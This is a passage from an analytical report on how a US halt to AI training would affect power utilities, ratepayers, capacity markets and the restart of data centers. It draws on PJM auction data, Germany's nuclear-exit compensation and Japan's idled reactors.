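In 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the nuclear exit was largely lawful but that the companies deserved compensation for electricity they could no longer produce, although an earlier law had entitled them to generate it. They also deserved compensation for money they had invested because of the 2010 extension of plant lifetimes, before the government reversed it. After more litigation, the government agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.4 billion and RWE €880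 million.

An American halt would not automatically lead to similar payments. The German companies owned the reactors that the law closed, and they had a legal right to generate a stated amount of electricity. A training ban would restrict AI companies, while a utility could keep running its plants. The utility would lose money because a customer no longer needed the power.

American courts have been unsympathetic to that kind of loss. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a good price, but the government took over the steelmaker's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A utility that lost its data center customer to a halt would have an even weaker case, since the government would not be taking its electricity. An AI company whose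 buildings became useless might do better, but courts often uphold laws that reduce a business's value without compensating its owner.

Congress could still choose to pay. Without federal money, state regulators would divide the cost of a national policy among local ratepayers and shareholders, and Louisiana households could pay far more than people in states with few data centers. But if Congress promised to cover all losses, utilities could keep building at taxpayers' expense while it debated the halt. The German approach suggests that the government could avoid this by compensating utilities for spending before a set date, such as the day it announced the policy, and making them bear the risk of any later spending.

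### The arguments over who should bear the risk

Utilities argue that they will need most of the plants anyway. An Entergy vice president said that if Meta left after 15 years, the plants would be "a gift paid for by Meta" that could replace aging ones, according to BizMagSB. That could be true of the first three plants, although $2.6 billion would still be left to pay on them. It is less plausible for all ten, which would total 7,540 MW, about six times the peak demand of New Orleans. Entergy also says it needs Cottonwood for many customers, but a consultant to the regulators called the timing and size of Meta's demand "the principal drivers of the near-term shortfall," Mckendry reports.

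Consumer advocates want the contracts to last longer and shareholders to carry more of the risk. Kunkel asked for a first contract of 25 years instead of 15. She also wanted regulators to say in advance that, if Meta cancelled, Entergy could not charge other customers for what it had spent before the contract took effect. This condition would be particularly useful in a halt, because it would discourage a utility from starting work for a customer that hadn't yet committed. Large industrial customers, including Dow and ExxonMobil, also objected to the first Meta deal, which they said would raise Entergy's electricity needs in Louisiana by about 30%.

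Technology companies say they already cover their own costs. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it had worked with Entergy so that other consumers "aren't paying our costs." The companies can also argue that they shouldn't pay for decades in which other people use a plant, though in a halt other people might not want the power. Klaus and MacCarthy suggest that AI companies should pay for infrastructure in advance, since they can afford it more easily than utilities can. In late 2025, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet were together worth about eight times as much as all the utilities in the S&P 500.

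Utility investors want growth and assurance that regulators will let them recover its cost. Entergy's shares rose 7% the day it announced the seven plants in March. By August, analysts were questioning whether utilities could complete all their projects and recover the costs, and one at TD Cowen called affordability a "key constraint," according to Utility Dive. Investors would demand higher returns if regulators made them bear the losses from a halt. On $12.9 billion of plants, one extra percentage point of return would cost customers up to $129 million a year, which might be a reasonable price for protection against losing billions.

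### The White House pledge and the bills to make it law

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's voluntary *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), promising to protect other customers from the cost of powering their data centers. The companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and to pay for the grid upgrades that serve their data centers. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not."

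The last promise may not fully cover a halt, because it applies to power and equipment that are "brought online" to serve data centers. A plant that was half finished when a halt began would not be online, so the company could argue that it owed nothing for it under this promise. The promise to supply new power applies to "new energy demands," and a company that had stopped building would have few of those. However, the introduction calls on companies to pay the full cost of their energy "no matter what."

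The pledge contains no penalties or means of enforcement, so a company that stopped building would probably face only bad publicity for breaking it. A utility might argue in court that it had relied on the promise when it started a plant, but it would struggle to show how much the company had promised to pay, because the pledge leaves the rates to later negotiations. A signed contract with a utility binds a company whether or not it signed the pledge.

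Nearly 200 more signers, including governors and electric companies, later joined the pledge, according to Twyman's *Trump, GOP governors pledge ratepayer protections from data centers*. By September there were more than 300 signers, but the additional names don't make the pledge any easier to enforce.

The House voted 417 to 3 in September to turn parts of the pledge into law. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) explains that the bill would require states to consider standards under which data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. States could still reject the standards. Later that month, Senate Democrats blocked the measure, which they saw as little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026).

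Louisiana has tried to give its version of the pledge more force. Since October, it has required companies that want its sales tax exemption for data centers to commit in writing to protecting existing customers. But the director of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, told Mckendry's news service that the state has no clear way to compel a data center to comply. The state would also lose most of its leverage in a halt, because the exemption would be worth much less to a company that had stopped buying equipment.

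A rival bill from Senator Martin Heinrich, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, would go further than the House bill by requiring AI companies and other very large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need. If they paid before or during construction, ratepayers would be much less exposed to a halt, because the utility would already have the money. But Roll Call describes the bill as covering grid infrastructure, which may not include power plants, the largest part of what Entergy plans to build for Meta.

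## Selling the power to other users

Everyone left with costs after a halt would lose less if someone else bought the electricity. The owner of a plant on the grid can nearly always find a buyer, but the price may be much lower than the owner expected.

### How the power reaches a new buyer

| Route | Who buys | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly energy market | Everyone on the same grid | Within the hour |
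| Transfer of a contract | One company, such as a retailer or another AI developer | Weeks to months |
| Capacity auction | The grid operator, for electricity suppliers | Usually for a year that starts two or three years later |
| New factories | Their owners | Several years |
| Electric cars and heating | Households and businesses | Gradually, over many years |

In the hourly market, the grid operator runs the cheapest plants first, and the last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. If data centers use 500 MW less, the operator turns down the most expensive 500 MW. A reactor that had been supplying a data center keeps running, and its power replaces power from costlier plants. When a combined-cycle plant sets the price instead of a small turbine, every seller gets about $12 per MWh less for that hour, at the fuel costs given earlier.

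Capacity auctions respond much more slowly. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) describes the auction held in July, which set prices through May 2029. A two-year halt beginning in January 2027 would end before prices from any later base auction took effect. Until then, an owner with spare capacity would have to find a private buyer or use one of PJM's smaller incremental auctions, which adjust for changes in the demand forecast. But PJM might not want to buy, because the halt would also have lowered that forecast.

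Transferring a contract changes who pays for the power but not how much the grid has to spare. Cheap power might attract new factories, which would add demand. However, few companies would build a factory to last 30 years if the surplus that made its power cheap could vanish when AI training resumed.

### How much other users could absorb

Suppose American AI campuses draw 15 GW when a halt begins. In the earlier base case, a training ban frees 16% of that, or 2.4 GW. If all work stops and the servers sit idle, the halt frees 12 GW.

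Growth in demand from other users could absorb these amounts fairly quickly. McKinsey expects data centers to need almost 30 GW of additional power a year and to account for about 75% of the growth in US demand over the next decade. That implies demand from other users will grow by about 10 GW a year, enough to absorb 2.4 GW in three months and 12 GW in a little over a year. If their demand grew by only 0.5% a year, closer to the rate before the AI boom, it would add about 4 GW a year to a national peak of roughly 760 GW, and absorbing 12 GW would take about three years.

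*AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models the Texas electricity market with 8 GW of data center demand and 55 GW of other demand, which grows by 3% a year. If nobody built more plants, that growth would absorb 2 GW of the data centers' power in about 14 months and all 8 GW in four and a half years. Texas has no capacity auction, so it has no direct equivalent of PJM's reserve shortfall.

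PJM's July auction left it 6,831 MW short of its target, with enough plants and other resources to cover the forecast peak plus 14.7%, rather than the 20% it wanted. PJM discounts each plant's capacity for the chance that it won't be available, so it requires only 0.94 MW of this discounted capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak load. The forecast peak would therefore have to fall by about 7.3 GW, or 4.4%, to close the gap. Even if 6 GW of the 12 GW in the larger example were in PJM, the region would still be short of reserves.

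But the shortfall comes largely from the expected demand of data centers that haven't opened. PJM planned a one-time "backstop" purchase of 6,800 MW to fill it. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that by November, after utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 MW. Much of the shortfall that freed power would fill could therefore disappear even without a halt.

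The demand growth that a halt prevents matters more than the load it switches off. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reported that PJM told regulators data center demand could rise by 70 GW by 2038. That is almost 6 GW a year, so cancelling about 15 months of growth would close the July shortfall.

### Old plants that could close

In the first few years, replacing old plants could use more of the surplus power than new customers could. McKinsey estimates that 50 to 75 GW of coal and older gas-fired capacity could retire by 2030, as many of the plants pass 65 years old. Utilities have been postponing some closures and reopening retired plants to meet rising demand. If that demand stopped growing, the plants built for AI could replace these older ones.

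Owners would close any of the old plants that no longer covered their costs. Suppose a coal plant can sell 500 MW in the capacity market and needs $45 million a year from those sales to stay open. At July's price of $325 per MW per day, it earns $59 million a year. At $175, the lowest price the auction rules allowed, it earns $32 million and should close.

Several things could delay closures. PJM can pay a plant to stay open if the local grid depends on it, and in 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to keep running past its planned closing date. If a utility owns the plant, state regulators may also have to decide who pays its remaining cost. An owner who expected a short halt might keep an old plant open through a year or two of losses because reopening it could be expensive.

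### Whether the United States is building too much

McKinsey, a consultancy that advises power and technology companies, argues that the risk of building too much power is limited. It contrasts power plants with the fiber-optic cables laid before the dot-com crash, which could only carry data. Electricity has many other uses. McKinsey's estimate for 2030 is:

40 GW spare + 100 GW committed − 120 GW of new demand − 50 to 75 GW of retirements = a shortage of 30 to 55 GW

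This is reassuring about an ordinary slowdown, but less so about a halt, because 120 GW is also McKinsey's estimate of demand from new data centers. If a halt removed 25% to 46% of that growth, the shortage would be gone. If a halt removed all of the growth, the country would have 65 to 90 GW to spare even after the old plants closed. Other users would take roughly seven to nine years to absorb that surplus at 10 GW a year, and about two decades at 4 GW a year. The actual surplus would be smaller because owners would cancel many of the committed plants before finishing them.

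Amory Lovins, a physicist who has campaigned for energy efficiency and renewable power since the 1970s, warns in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) of a "12-figure overbuild," meaning at least $100 billion. He recalls that in 1999 the coal industry claimed information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Companies then built hundreds of unneeded plants, though deregulation also drove the gas boom of those years.

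Some of his evidence is now out of date. He pointed out that data centers' share of American electricity use rose only from 4.4% to 4.5% in 2024. According to Crosier and colleagues, it reached 4.8% in 2025, or more than 200 million MWh. The demand is real, but it may not last for the life of a power plant.

Lovins wants regulators to make developers guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance, so that insurers price the risk of default. This would work well for ordinary business failures. But insurers would either charge a lot to cover a halt or exclude it, because many customers could default at the same time.

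McKinsey's view looks more accurate for a halt that lets inference grow, because the power freed at running sites is small compared with the planned retirements. Lovins's warning fits a long halt that also stops construction, especially one that begins after utilities have finished most of the plants.

### Why the price matters more than the volume

Extra supply lowers the price of all the power sold in a market, not just the part that a halt frees. The model by Crosier and colleagues can show how large this effect is. It finds the average price at which demand equals supply. With their figures for Texas, where P is the price per MWh and X is data center demand in GW at a price of $30, the equation is:

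55 × (70 − P)/40 + X × ((150 − P)/120)² = 63

The first term is demand from ordinary users, who would stop buying if the average price reached $70. The second is demand from data centers, which would keep buying some power until the price reached $150. The right side is the supply of 63 GW. When X is 8, the price is $30.

If a halt cuts X to 6, the price falls to about $28.64. The 2 GW that the data centers no longer want is worth about $500 million a year at that price. But every other megawatt-hour also sells for $1.36 less, and over a year's sales of 552 million MWh this costs plant owners about $750 million. The owners as a group lose more from the lower price than the freed power is worth, and their customers gain what they lose. (Long-term contracts at fixed prices would delay part of this.)

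The real price could fall further than in the model, because the model's ordinary users react strongly to prices. At $30, a 1% price rise makes them cut their use by 0.75%, much more than most households would within a year. If they reacted a fifth as strongly, the same halt would lower the price by about $5.30, and owners would lose $2.9 billion a year.

The paper studies growth rather than a halt. In its main result, the average Texas price rises from $30 to between $46 and $49 over six years, even though investors build as much as is profitable. They build no more than that because each new plant lowers the price that their existing plants earn. The model probably overstates the increase because it treats all the plants as belonging to one investor, while real owners don't mind lowering their rivals' prices. When supply instead grows at roughly its historical pace, the average price after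 six years is only $33.43.

Investors decide whether to build power plants based on the prices they expect. If an owner expected $46 to $49 per MWh and a halt kept the price at $30, a 1 GW plant running all year would earn $140 million to $166 million less than planned, even if it sold everything it generated. A technology company reselling power from a nuclear contract would also earn less at the lower price.

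### A worked example with PJM's capacity prices

Capacity prices can stay flat for a while as demand falls and then drop suddenly. The table compares reserves and prices in PJM's last five main auctions. The last column shows how far the forecast peak for 2028/29, about 166 GW, would have to fall to put reserves in the same position relative to the target as in each auction.

| Delivery year | Reserves compared with target | Price per MW per day | Fall in peak load needed |
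|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 2.7 points above | $28.92 | 10.8 GW |
| 2025/26 | 0.7 points above | $269.92 | 8.2 GW |
| 2026/27 | 0.3 points above | $329.17 (cap) | 7.7 GW |
| 2027/28 | 5.1 points below | $333.44 (cap) | 0.3 GW |
| 2028/29 | 5.3 points below | $325.00 (cap) | None |

PJM's capacity price for 2026/27 was at its cap even though PJM had bought slightly more capacity than it needed. A halt that cut peak demand by 5 GW might therefore not lower the capacity price ratepayers pay, while an 11 GW cut could send it to its floor. These thresholds are rough because PJM changed how it rates plants before the 2025/26 auction, which also raised prices.

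Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that the 2027/28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the price cap, Utility Dive reported. That implies an uncapped price of roughly $530, so demand could have fallen considerably without lowering the capped price.

Now suppose a halt moves a future auction from the $325 cap to the $175 floor, and PJM buys the same 138,318 MW as in July. The yearly saving for buyers is:

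138,318 MW × ($325 − $175) × 365 = $7.6 billion

A household that uses 3 kW when demand peaks needs about 2.8 kW of capacity. It would save about $154 a year, or $13 a month, if its supplier passed on the full reduction. A plant owner with 1,000 MW of capacity to sell would lose $55 million a year, whether or not the plant had ever served a data center.

The market monitor's work suggests this size is realistic. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) estimates that data centers, including those still only in the forecast, added $7.27 billion to the cost of the 2026/27 auction. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports the monitor's estimate that data centers added $29.4 billion across the last four main auctions, or 46% of their total cost.

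Lower prices would not help all electricity customers. In states where utilities own power plants, money from selling spare power can reduce customers' bills. Lower market prices would shrink that income just as the utilities had more power to sell.

Owners would probably respond by closing plants and building fewer new ones, which would push prices up again. Developers were already building little for PJM, and the July auction attracted only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades at the capped price. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes this to uncertainty about data center growth and future market rules. If investors also took the risk of a halt seriously, they would build even less, and there would be less surplus to sell.

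### Location and fuel

Freed power can help only the users that transmission lines can deliver it to. Late transmission projects significantly reduced how much power northern Virginia and parts of the Mid-Atlantic could import, according to PJM. The reduction didn't affect July's prices, because prices across the whole region were at the cap. After a halt, prices could fall sharply in areas with spare plants and stay higher in areas that depend on imports.

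A data center that shut down in Virginia would free power where it is scarce. Power from the gas plants planned for Meta in Louisiana would be harder to sell, because the plants could produce more than the area needs and are outside PJM. Texas can exchange only about 1 GW with the grids around it, so most of a surplus there would have to be used within the state. McKinsey notes that new high-voltage lines can take more than a decade in some parts of the country, which is longer than many possible halts would last.

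Gas plants also need fuel when they are called on to run. McKinsey expects competition for pipeline space to delay some plants, especially those that need a second pipeline for reliability. PJM reduces the amount of capacity a plant can sell if the plant might be unavailable when the grid is under stress. Its benchmark for new plants can sell only 79% of its full output, so a 1,000 MW version would earn $94 million a year at $325 per MW-day, instead of $119 million. A plant without a dependable fuel supply could earn even less.

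### AEP's 750 MW surplus

Four American Electric Power (AEP) utilities serving customers in Indiana, West Virginia, Kentucky and neighboring states have already tried to sell surplus capacity. They normally rely on their own plants instead of buying capacity in PJM's auctions, and in exchange the rules cap their auction sales at 1,300 MW. PJM (2025) told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that the utilities had already sold 1,237.3 MW in the main auction for 2026/27. At $329.17 per MW-day, that sale was worth about $149 million for the year. The utilities then asked FERC to waive the cap so they could offer up to 750 MW more in an incremental auction in February 2026.

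Jaffe (2025), in *Utilities adopt large load tariffs to cope with the costs*, wrote that AEP had acquired the 750 MW for data centers that never appeared. According to Utility Dive, that explanation came from two opponents of the waiver, the market monitor and a group of independent power producers, who said in separate filings that it appeared to be true. The monitor objected that AEP's customers guaranteed the cost of its capacity, so AEP could undercut owners who risked their own money. The producers said "flooding the market" would hurt them. PJM supported AEP because PJM had bought only 139 MW more than it needed in its main auction.

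FERC refused the waiver in February. By then PJM's demand forecast had fallen and its plants' ratings had improved, leaving PJM with 2,630 MW more than at the time of the main auction. PJM was also not buying capacity in AEP's part of the region. Utility Dive reported that FERC blamed AEP's excess capacity on the company's "own business decisions." This is consistent with the opponents' explanation but doesn't confirm that the capacity was meant for data centers.

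There is no public figure for what AEP paid for the capacity or lost on it. At the main auction's price, 750 MW would have earned $90 million over the year, though an incremental auction might have paid less. AEP's customers probably bore most of the cost, given the monitor's description of how AEP recovers it and AEP's argument that the sale would reduce customers' fuel charges. The plants could still sell electricity in the hourly market, so the lost capacity payments overstate the net loss.

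The surplus may also have been temporary. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that by October 2026, large customers across AEP's whole system had signed contracts for 84 GW, more than 100 times the 750 MW that AEP couldn't sell. In a halt, many of those customers might not arrive, and other utilities would be trying to sell their own surplus at the same time.

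## Keeping capacity in reserve and restarting after a halt

An owner that sells spare power during a halt recovers some of its costs but may not get the power back when training resumes. Holding the capacity for AI avoids that problem but costs from about $20 million a year per GW for a simple gas turbine to more than $200 million for a reactor.

### What holding capacity involves

An unused grid connection needs little work. The customer keeps paying its minimum bill, which was $102 million a year for 1,000 MW in the Ohio example, and the utility maintains the substation as usual.

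To mothball a gas plant, crews drain and dry the boilers and pipes, pass dry air through the turbines to prevent rust, and turn the shafts occasionally so they don't bend. Most of the staff leave. Reopening the plant takes weeks or months of inspections, repairs and hiring. The owner also has to keep the plant's permits and grid rights. In PJM, a plant that formally closes generally loses its right to deliver capacity after a year unless the owner reuses that right.

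A reactor is much harder to mothball cheaply. It still needs guards, maintenance crews and licensed operators who train regularly, and its used fuel needs cooling. An owner that tells American regulators it has closed a reactor for good loses the authority to run it, which is why the owners of Crane, Duane Arnold and Palisades needed new approvals to restart them.

PJM has default figures for what an owner could save each year by closing an existing plant, including staff, maintenance and insurance. It also has default figures for the income a new plant would need each year to repay its construction and cover its fixed costs. The table converts the 2028/29 values in Langbein's *Periodic Review of Default Gross CONE and Gross ACR Values* (2026) into dollars per GW. The building times come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026).

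| Plant | Keeping an existing GW available for a year | Yearly income a new GW would need | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gas turbine | $21 million | $159 million | 2 years |
| Combined-cycle gas | $45 million | $218 million | 3 years |
| Reactor | $214–235 million | $1,029 million | 6 years |

EIA puts fixed operating and maintenance costs for a new combined-cycle gas plant at $13 million to $16 million per GW a year. That covers keeping the plant ready to run, so mothballing it should cost less. EIA's building times are optimistic because they don't reflect the turbine queue, which already reaches 2031. Its construction cost of about $1.1 billion per GW also looks low, since Entergy expects to pay $2.4 billion per GW for its seven new plants in Louisiana.

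Whether a finished gas plant is worth holding depends on how likely someone is to need it. Suppose holding 1 GW costs $45 million a year, replacing it would cost $2.4 billion, and the discount rate is 8%. Over a five-year halt, the present value of the holding cost is $180 million, and that of the replacement cost is $1.63 billion. The owner should therefore hold the plant if it sees at least an 11% chance of needing it after the halt. The required chance is 2% for a one-year halt, 27% for ten years and 86% for twenty. It would be higher if the owner could sell the turbines for a good price.

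Many owners of grid-connected plants would not need to make that bet, because other electricity users would pay to keep the plants open. At the lowest price PJM's July auction allowed, a typical new gas plant would earn about $50 million a year per GW in capacity payments alone, slightly more than the holding cost. Old coal plants would be at greater risk of closing. *2026 PJM Gross Avoidable Costs for Existing Generation* (Newell, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a draft for PJM, estimates that coal now costs as much to keep available as combined-cycle gas, about $49 million per GW. An owner with both would normally close the coal plant first, since gas plants are younger and usually cheaper to run.

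### Who would pay

AI companies would have the strongest reason to pay for reserve capacity during a short halt. On the figures above, holding a 1 GW gas plant and its customer's grid connection would cost about $147 million a year, or $1.5 billion over ten years. BloombergNEF puts revenue at $1.76 billion per GW per month. At that rate, opening a 1 GW campus nine months sooner would cover ten years of holding costs even if only a tenth of the revenue were profit.

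That calculation assumes the company knows it will need the campus. In a halt with no end date, its managers would have to defend the expense every year against newer uses for the money. Large companies with growing inference businesses could justify a few years of payments, partly because their contracts would require most of that spending anyway. A smaller developer with no income from the site would probably give up the site much sooner.

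For a halt of ten years or more, governments are the most likely to pay for idle capacity. Germany, for example, began moving 2.7 GW of old lignite plants into standby in 2016, at a cost of about €230 million a year, and let 1.9 GW return to the market in 2022, when Russian gas ran short. But Germany was paying for reliable electricity, and a government that had just banned AI training would find it harder to justify paying to keep power ready for more training.

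### Japan's idled reactors

Japan has the best evidence on what happens to large power plants that stand idle for years. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, all 54 of its commercial reactors stopped. *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), from the industry association JAIF, lists 15 that had returned to commercial operation by August 2026. Owners had permanently closed 21, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants, and the other 18 remained out of commercial operation.

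| Time since the disaster | Reactors back in commercial operation |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 |
| 10 years | 9 |
| 15 years | 14 |

Japan's 15 restarted reactors have a combined capacity of 14.6 GW, out of the 33.1 GW that owners have kept, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). Ten of them restarted more than seven years after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

The Japan Times (2015) reported that nine utilities spent about ¥1.4 trillion maintaining idle reactors in the year to March 2015. Those utilities had about 42 GW of reactors, so the cost was roughly ¥34 billion per GW, or $300 million at the exchange rate of the time. Some of that was depreciation on past spending. *Idled reactor upkeep bleeding utilities by ¥1.2 trillion* (The Japan Times, 2013) explained that the companies couldn't quickly cut staff costs or write off depreciation, and that customers would pay through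 their bills.

Five of the utilities also kept honoring their contracts with Japan Atomic Power, which sells them nuclear electricity, through a long stoppage. They paid it about ¥130 billion that year even though its reactors were idle. One of those reactors, Tokai-2, still hasn't restarted, and in 2024 regulators refused to let another, Tsuruga-2, restart.

Restarting the reactors required spending on safety upgrades as well as upkeep. The power companies' estimates for the upgrades reached ¥6.09 trillion in January 2023, according to Japan Today's *Safety costs at nuclear plants in Japan exceed 6 tril. yen*. Spread over 33 GW, that is about ¥184 billion per GW. At these average costs, 14 years of upkeep plus the upgrades for a 1,356 MW reactor would come to almost ¥900 billion. Local media put the price of a new reactor at ¥1 trillion, with a wait of perhaps 20 years, according to Terra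 Daily. The main saving from a restart would therefore be time.

The 1,356 MW reactor is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which belongs to TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plants. It stopped in March 2012, and its history helps to separate the causes of delay:

- TEPCO applied to restart it in September 2013, after new safety rules took effect. The review took more than four years.
- Regulators approved the design in December 2017. The governor of Niigata, the local prefecture, consented only in November 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2025).
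- TEPCO started the reactor two months later, stopped to investigate a problem with the generating equipment, and began commercial operation in April 2026.

The old machinery held up the restart for only weeks or months. Nuclear Engineering International attributes much of the eight-year delay after the approval to security breaches at the plant and late safety upgrades, so the governor was not to blame for all of it. The governor's consent is not legally binding, according to JAIF, but TEPCO waited for it.

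New construction has been a bigger physical obstacle than old equipment. In 2023, builders found gaps in the concrete under Tokai-2's seawall, and the plant's owner has moved the end of the safety work from December 2026 to February 2029, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期* (2026). Reactors must also shut down again if they don't have separate anti-terrorism facilities within five years after regulators approve their main construction plans. TEPCO has had to revise the schedule for those facilities at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of uneven concrete, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ* (2026).

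Lost experience made restarts harder but did not prevent them. About 60% of the staff due to operate Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7 had never done so, and they trained on simulators and at other plants. At Onagawa, in northern Japan, the utility sent new staff to thermal power plants and paired them with veterans, according to Energy Connects' *Japan's Nuclear Power Revival Threatened by Lack of Workers*.

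Strong political support did not remove these obstacles. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Japan's prime minister announced plans to have nine units running by that winter and seven more by the following summer. Japan missed both targets, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) reports that the owner of the Hamaoka plant withdrew its restart application in September 2026 after a scandal over falsified earthquake data.

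A training halt would disrupt American reactors much less than the Fukushima accident disrupted Japan's. It would not cast doubt on their safety, and they could keep running and sell their power to other customers. Japan's experience is more relevant to data centers. If a halt followed a serious AI accident, a campus with working chips and a live substation could still wait years for new rules and local consent, as Japan's reactors did.

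The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, shut the Browns Ferry 1 reactor in Alabama in 1985 over safety concerns and restarted it in 2007, after about five years of work costing roughly $1.8 billion. A public owner with no shareholders to satisfy can wait that long to restart a reactor.

### What sets the pace of a restart

Training could resume almost immediately on chips that had been running models for users during the halt. Expanding beyond that capacity would require more chips, buildings and power. Companies can work on all three at once, so the delay would be roughly the longest of the three lead times.

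Suppose a company has 1 GW running after a five-year halt and wants to add another. If it kept a finished, empty building with a live grid connection and a power supply, it needs only chips, which take about half a year. If it kept the connection and power but didn't build, it waits one to three years. If it gave up the connection too, and the grid needs expanding, it waits four to seven years. Compared with that last case, paying to keep the finished building, connection and power supply brings the second gigawatt forward by at least three and a half years.

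Chips might take much longer than half a year if the halt had shrunk the industry that makes them. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years and a new leading-edge factory four to five. If MIRI's treaty had led some factories to close, spare power could sit unused while companies waited for chips. If chip makers instead kept improving their products and work per watt rose 30% a year, a 1 GW campus refitted after five years could do 3.7 times as much computing on the same power.

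The next table follows the different kinds of capacity through halts of three lengths. It assumes that:

- the halt covers all American companies and stops training but not inference or construction;
- nobody knows in advance when it will end;
- the large technology companies stay solvent;
- demand from other users grows by about 10 GW a year, in line with McKinsey's forecast.

| | One year | Five years | Ten years |
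|---|---|---|---|
| Running plants | Keep running, mostly for the same campuses | Keep running, with more of the power going to other users | Keep running, except some of the oldest |
| Half-built plants | Most work continues | Owners finish the advanced ones for other users and cancel the rest | Finished plants serve others, and cancelled projects start again |
| Unfilled turbine orders | Most buyers keep them | Many buyers cancel or resell | Buyers place new orders |
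| Queue places | Most developers keep them | Most expire or lapse for lack of payment | Developers apply again |
| Power resold on ten-year contracts | Little, since most sellers prefer short contracts | At least five years left to run | The earliest contracts are about to end |
| Likely scarcest input at restart | Chips for newly finished sites | Grid connections | Grid connections, or chips if factories have closed |

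A one-year halt is the case in which available power would contribute most to a jump in AI training afterward. Data center campuses due to open that year could still get their buildings and grid connections, and developers could order chips as soon as they expected the halt to end. A year's worth of new sites might then start training within a few months. Waiting for power would account for very little of the time AI developers lost.

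After five years, power would be more likely to slow the restart. AI companies would still have their running campuses, perhaps with better chips, but they would have let most plans for new ones lapse. The turbine queue would probably be shorter, so a new gas plant might take closer to EIA's figure of three years. Grid connections would then become the main delay. Some abandoned projects might find buyers, as V.C. Summer's unfinished reactors did eight years after construction stopped, but the new owners would have to finish them.

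After a ten-year halt, little of the capacity built for AI would still be available for it. One exception would be power that a buyer had kept under a long power purchase agreement and resold through short contracts. A 20-year agreement that started in 2027 would still have about ten years left. The grid would also be larger by then, so a region with spare lines and plants could connect a new campus faster than it can today.

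Power demand after a halt would also depend on how the halt ended. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition change its limits on training after the treaty took effect. If it raised them in small steps, companies' power demand would grow gradually, and even a large reserve would not cause a sudden jump in demand.

A halt long enough to hurt demand would stop many of the plants and connections that developers would otherwise have added each year. AI companies would therefore resume with less power than they would have had without the halt. The cases above do not suggest that the power available for AI would keep growing during a long halt.

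### Whether AI companies could take resold power back

A serious objection to this conclusion is that AI companies can pay so much for electricity that they might buy it back from whoever used it during the halt.

AI companies could outbid most businesses for electricity. A 1 GW campus running all year would pay $526 million for electricity at $60 per MWh. Computing hardware for the campus would cost $6 billion a year if it lasted five years, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per GW. Doubling the electricity price would therefore add less than 9% of the annual hardware cost. A factory that spends a large share of its budget on power couldn't match the offer. During the western power crisis of 2000–2001, Kaiser Aluminum found it more profitable to shut smelters in Washington State and resell their cheap federal electricity than to make metal.

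On the grid, contracts to sell power to other users would do little to stop an AI company from restarting. If it had resold its power at a fixed price, it could buy replacement power for its customer and keep its own. If it had promised 1 GW at $55 per MWh and the market price had risen to $65, this would cost it a net $88 million a year. It would have less control if it had transferred the whole PPA to another company, because it would have to persuade the new holder to sell. At an off-grid plant, there might be no replacement power to buy, so a long contract with another user could prevent the AI company from using the plant.

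Reliability rules are a stronger constraint. Buying electricity doesn't give a company the right to draw it at a particular place. If a campus gave up its connection, the utility would have to do a new study, and the region would need enough plants to serve everyone when supply is tightest. PJM sets its reserve target so that it expects a shortage on about one day in ten years, and July's auction fell short of that target. If other users had absorbed the freed power by the end of a halt, many campuses returning at once could recreate the shortage. Campuses could return sooner if they agreed to shut down during shortages. This is easier for training than for serving users, because a company can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy.

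Public opposition would depend on what had happened to bills. In the Texas model described earlier, removing 2 GW of data center demand cut other buyers' yearly costs by hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Restoring that demand would reverse the saving. Utilities have a duty to serve households, so AI companies couldn't outbid households for service, but they could still raise the price households pay. State officials who had approved new campuses before the halt might refuse to approve them again. The Japanese case suggests that a company may wait for local consent even when the law doesn't require it.

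AI companies could therefore get power back quickly at campuses that had kept their grid connections. At new sites or ones they had given up, they could spend money on equipment and electricity, but that would not guarantee them permission to connect.

### The United States and China

China would have less trouble than the United States finding power after a halt. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, about eight times what the United States added in 2025. American developers planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to Enerdata's *US EIA forecasts record 86 GW of power capacity additions in 2026* (2026). About 80 GW of that was solar, wind and batteries. Batteries store electricity instead of generating it, and solar panels produce only about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so neither country's total measures the steady supply available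 to a data center.

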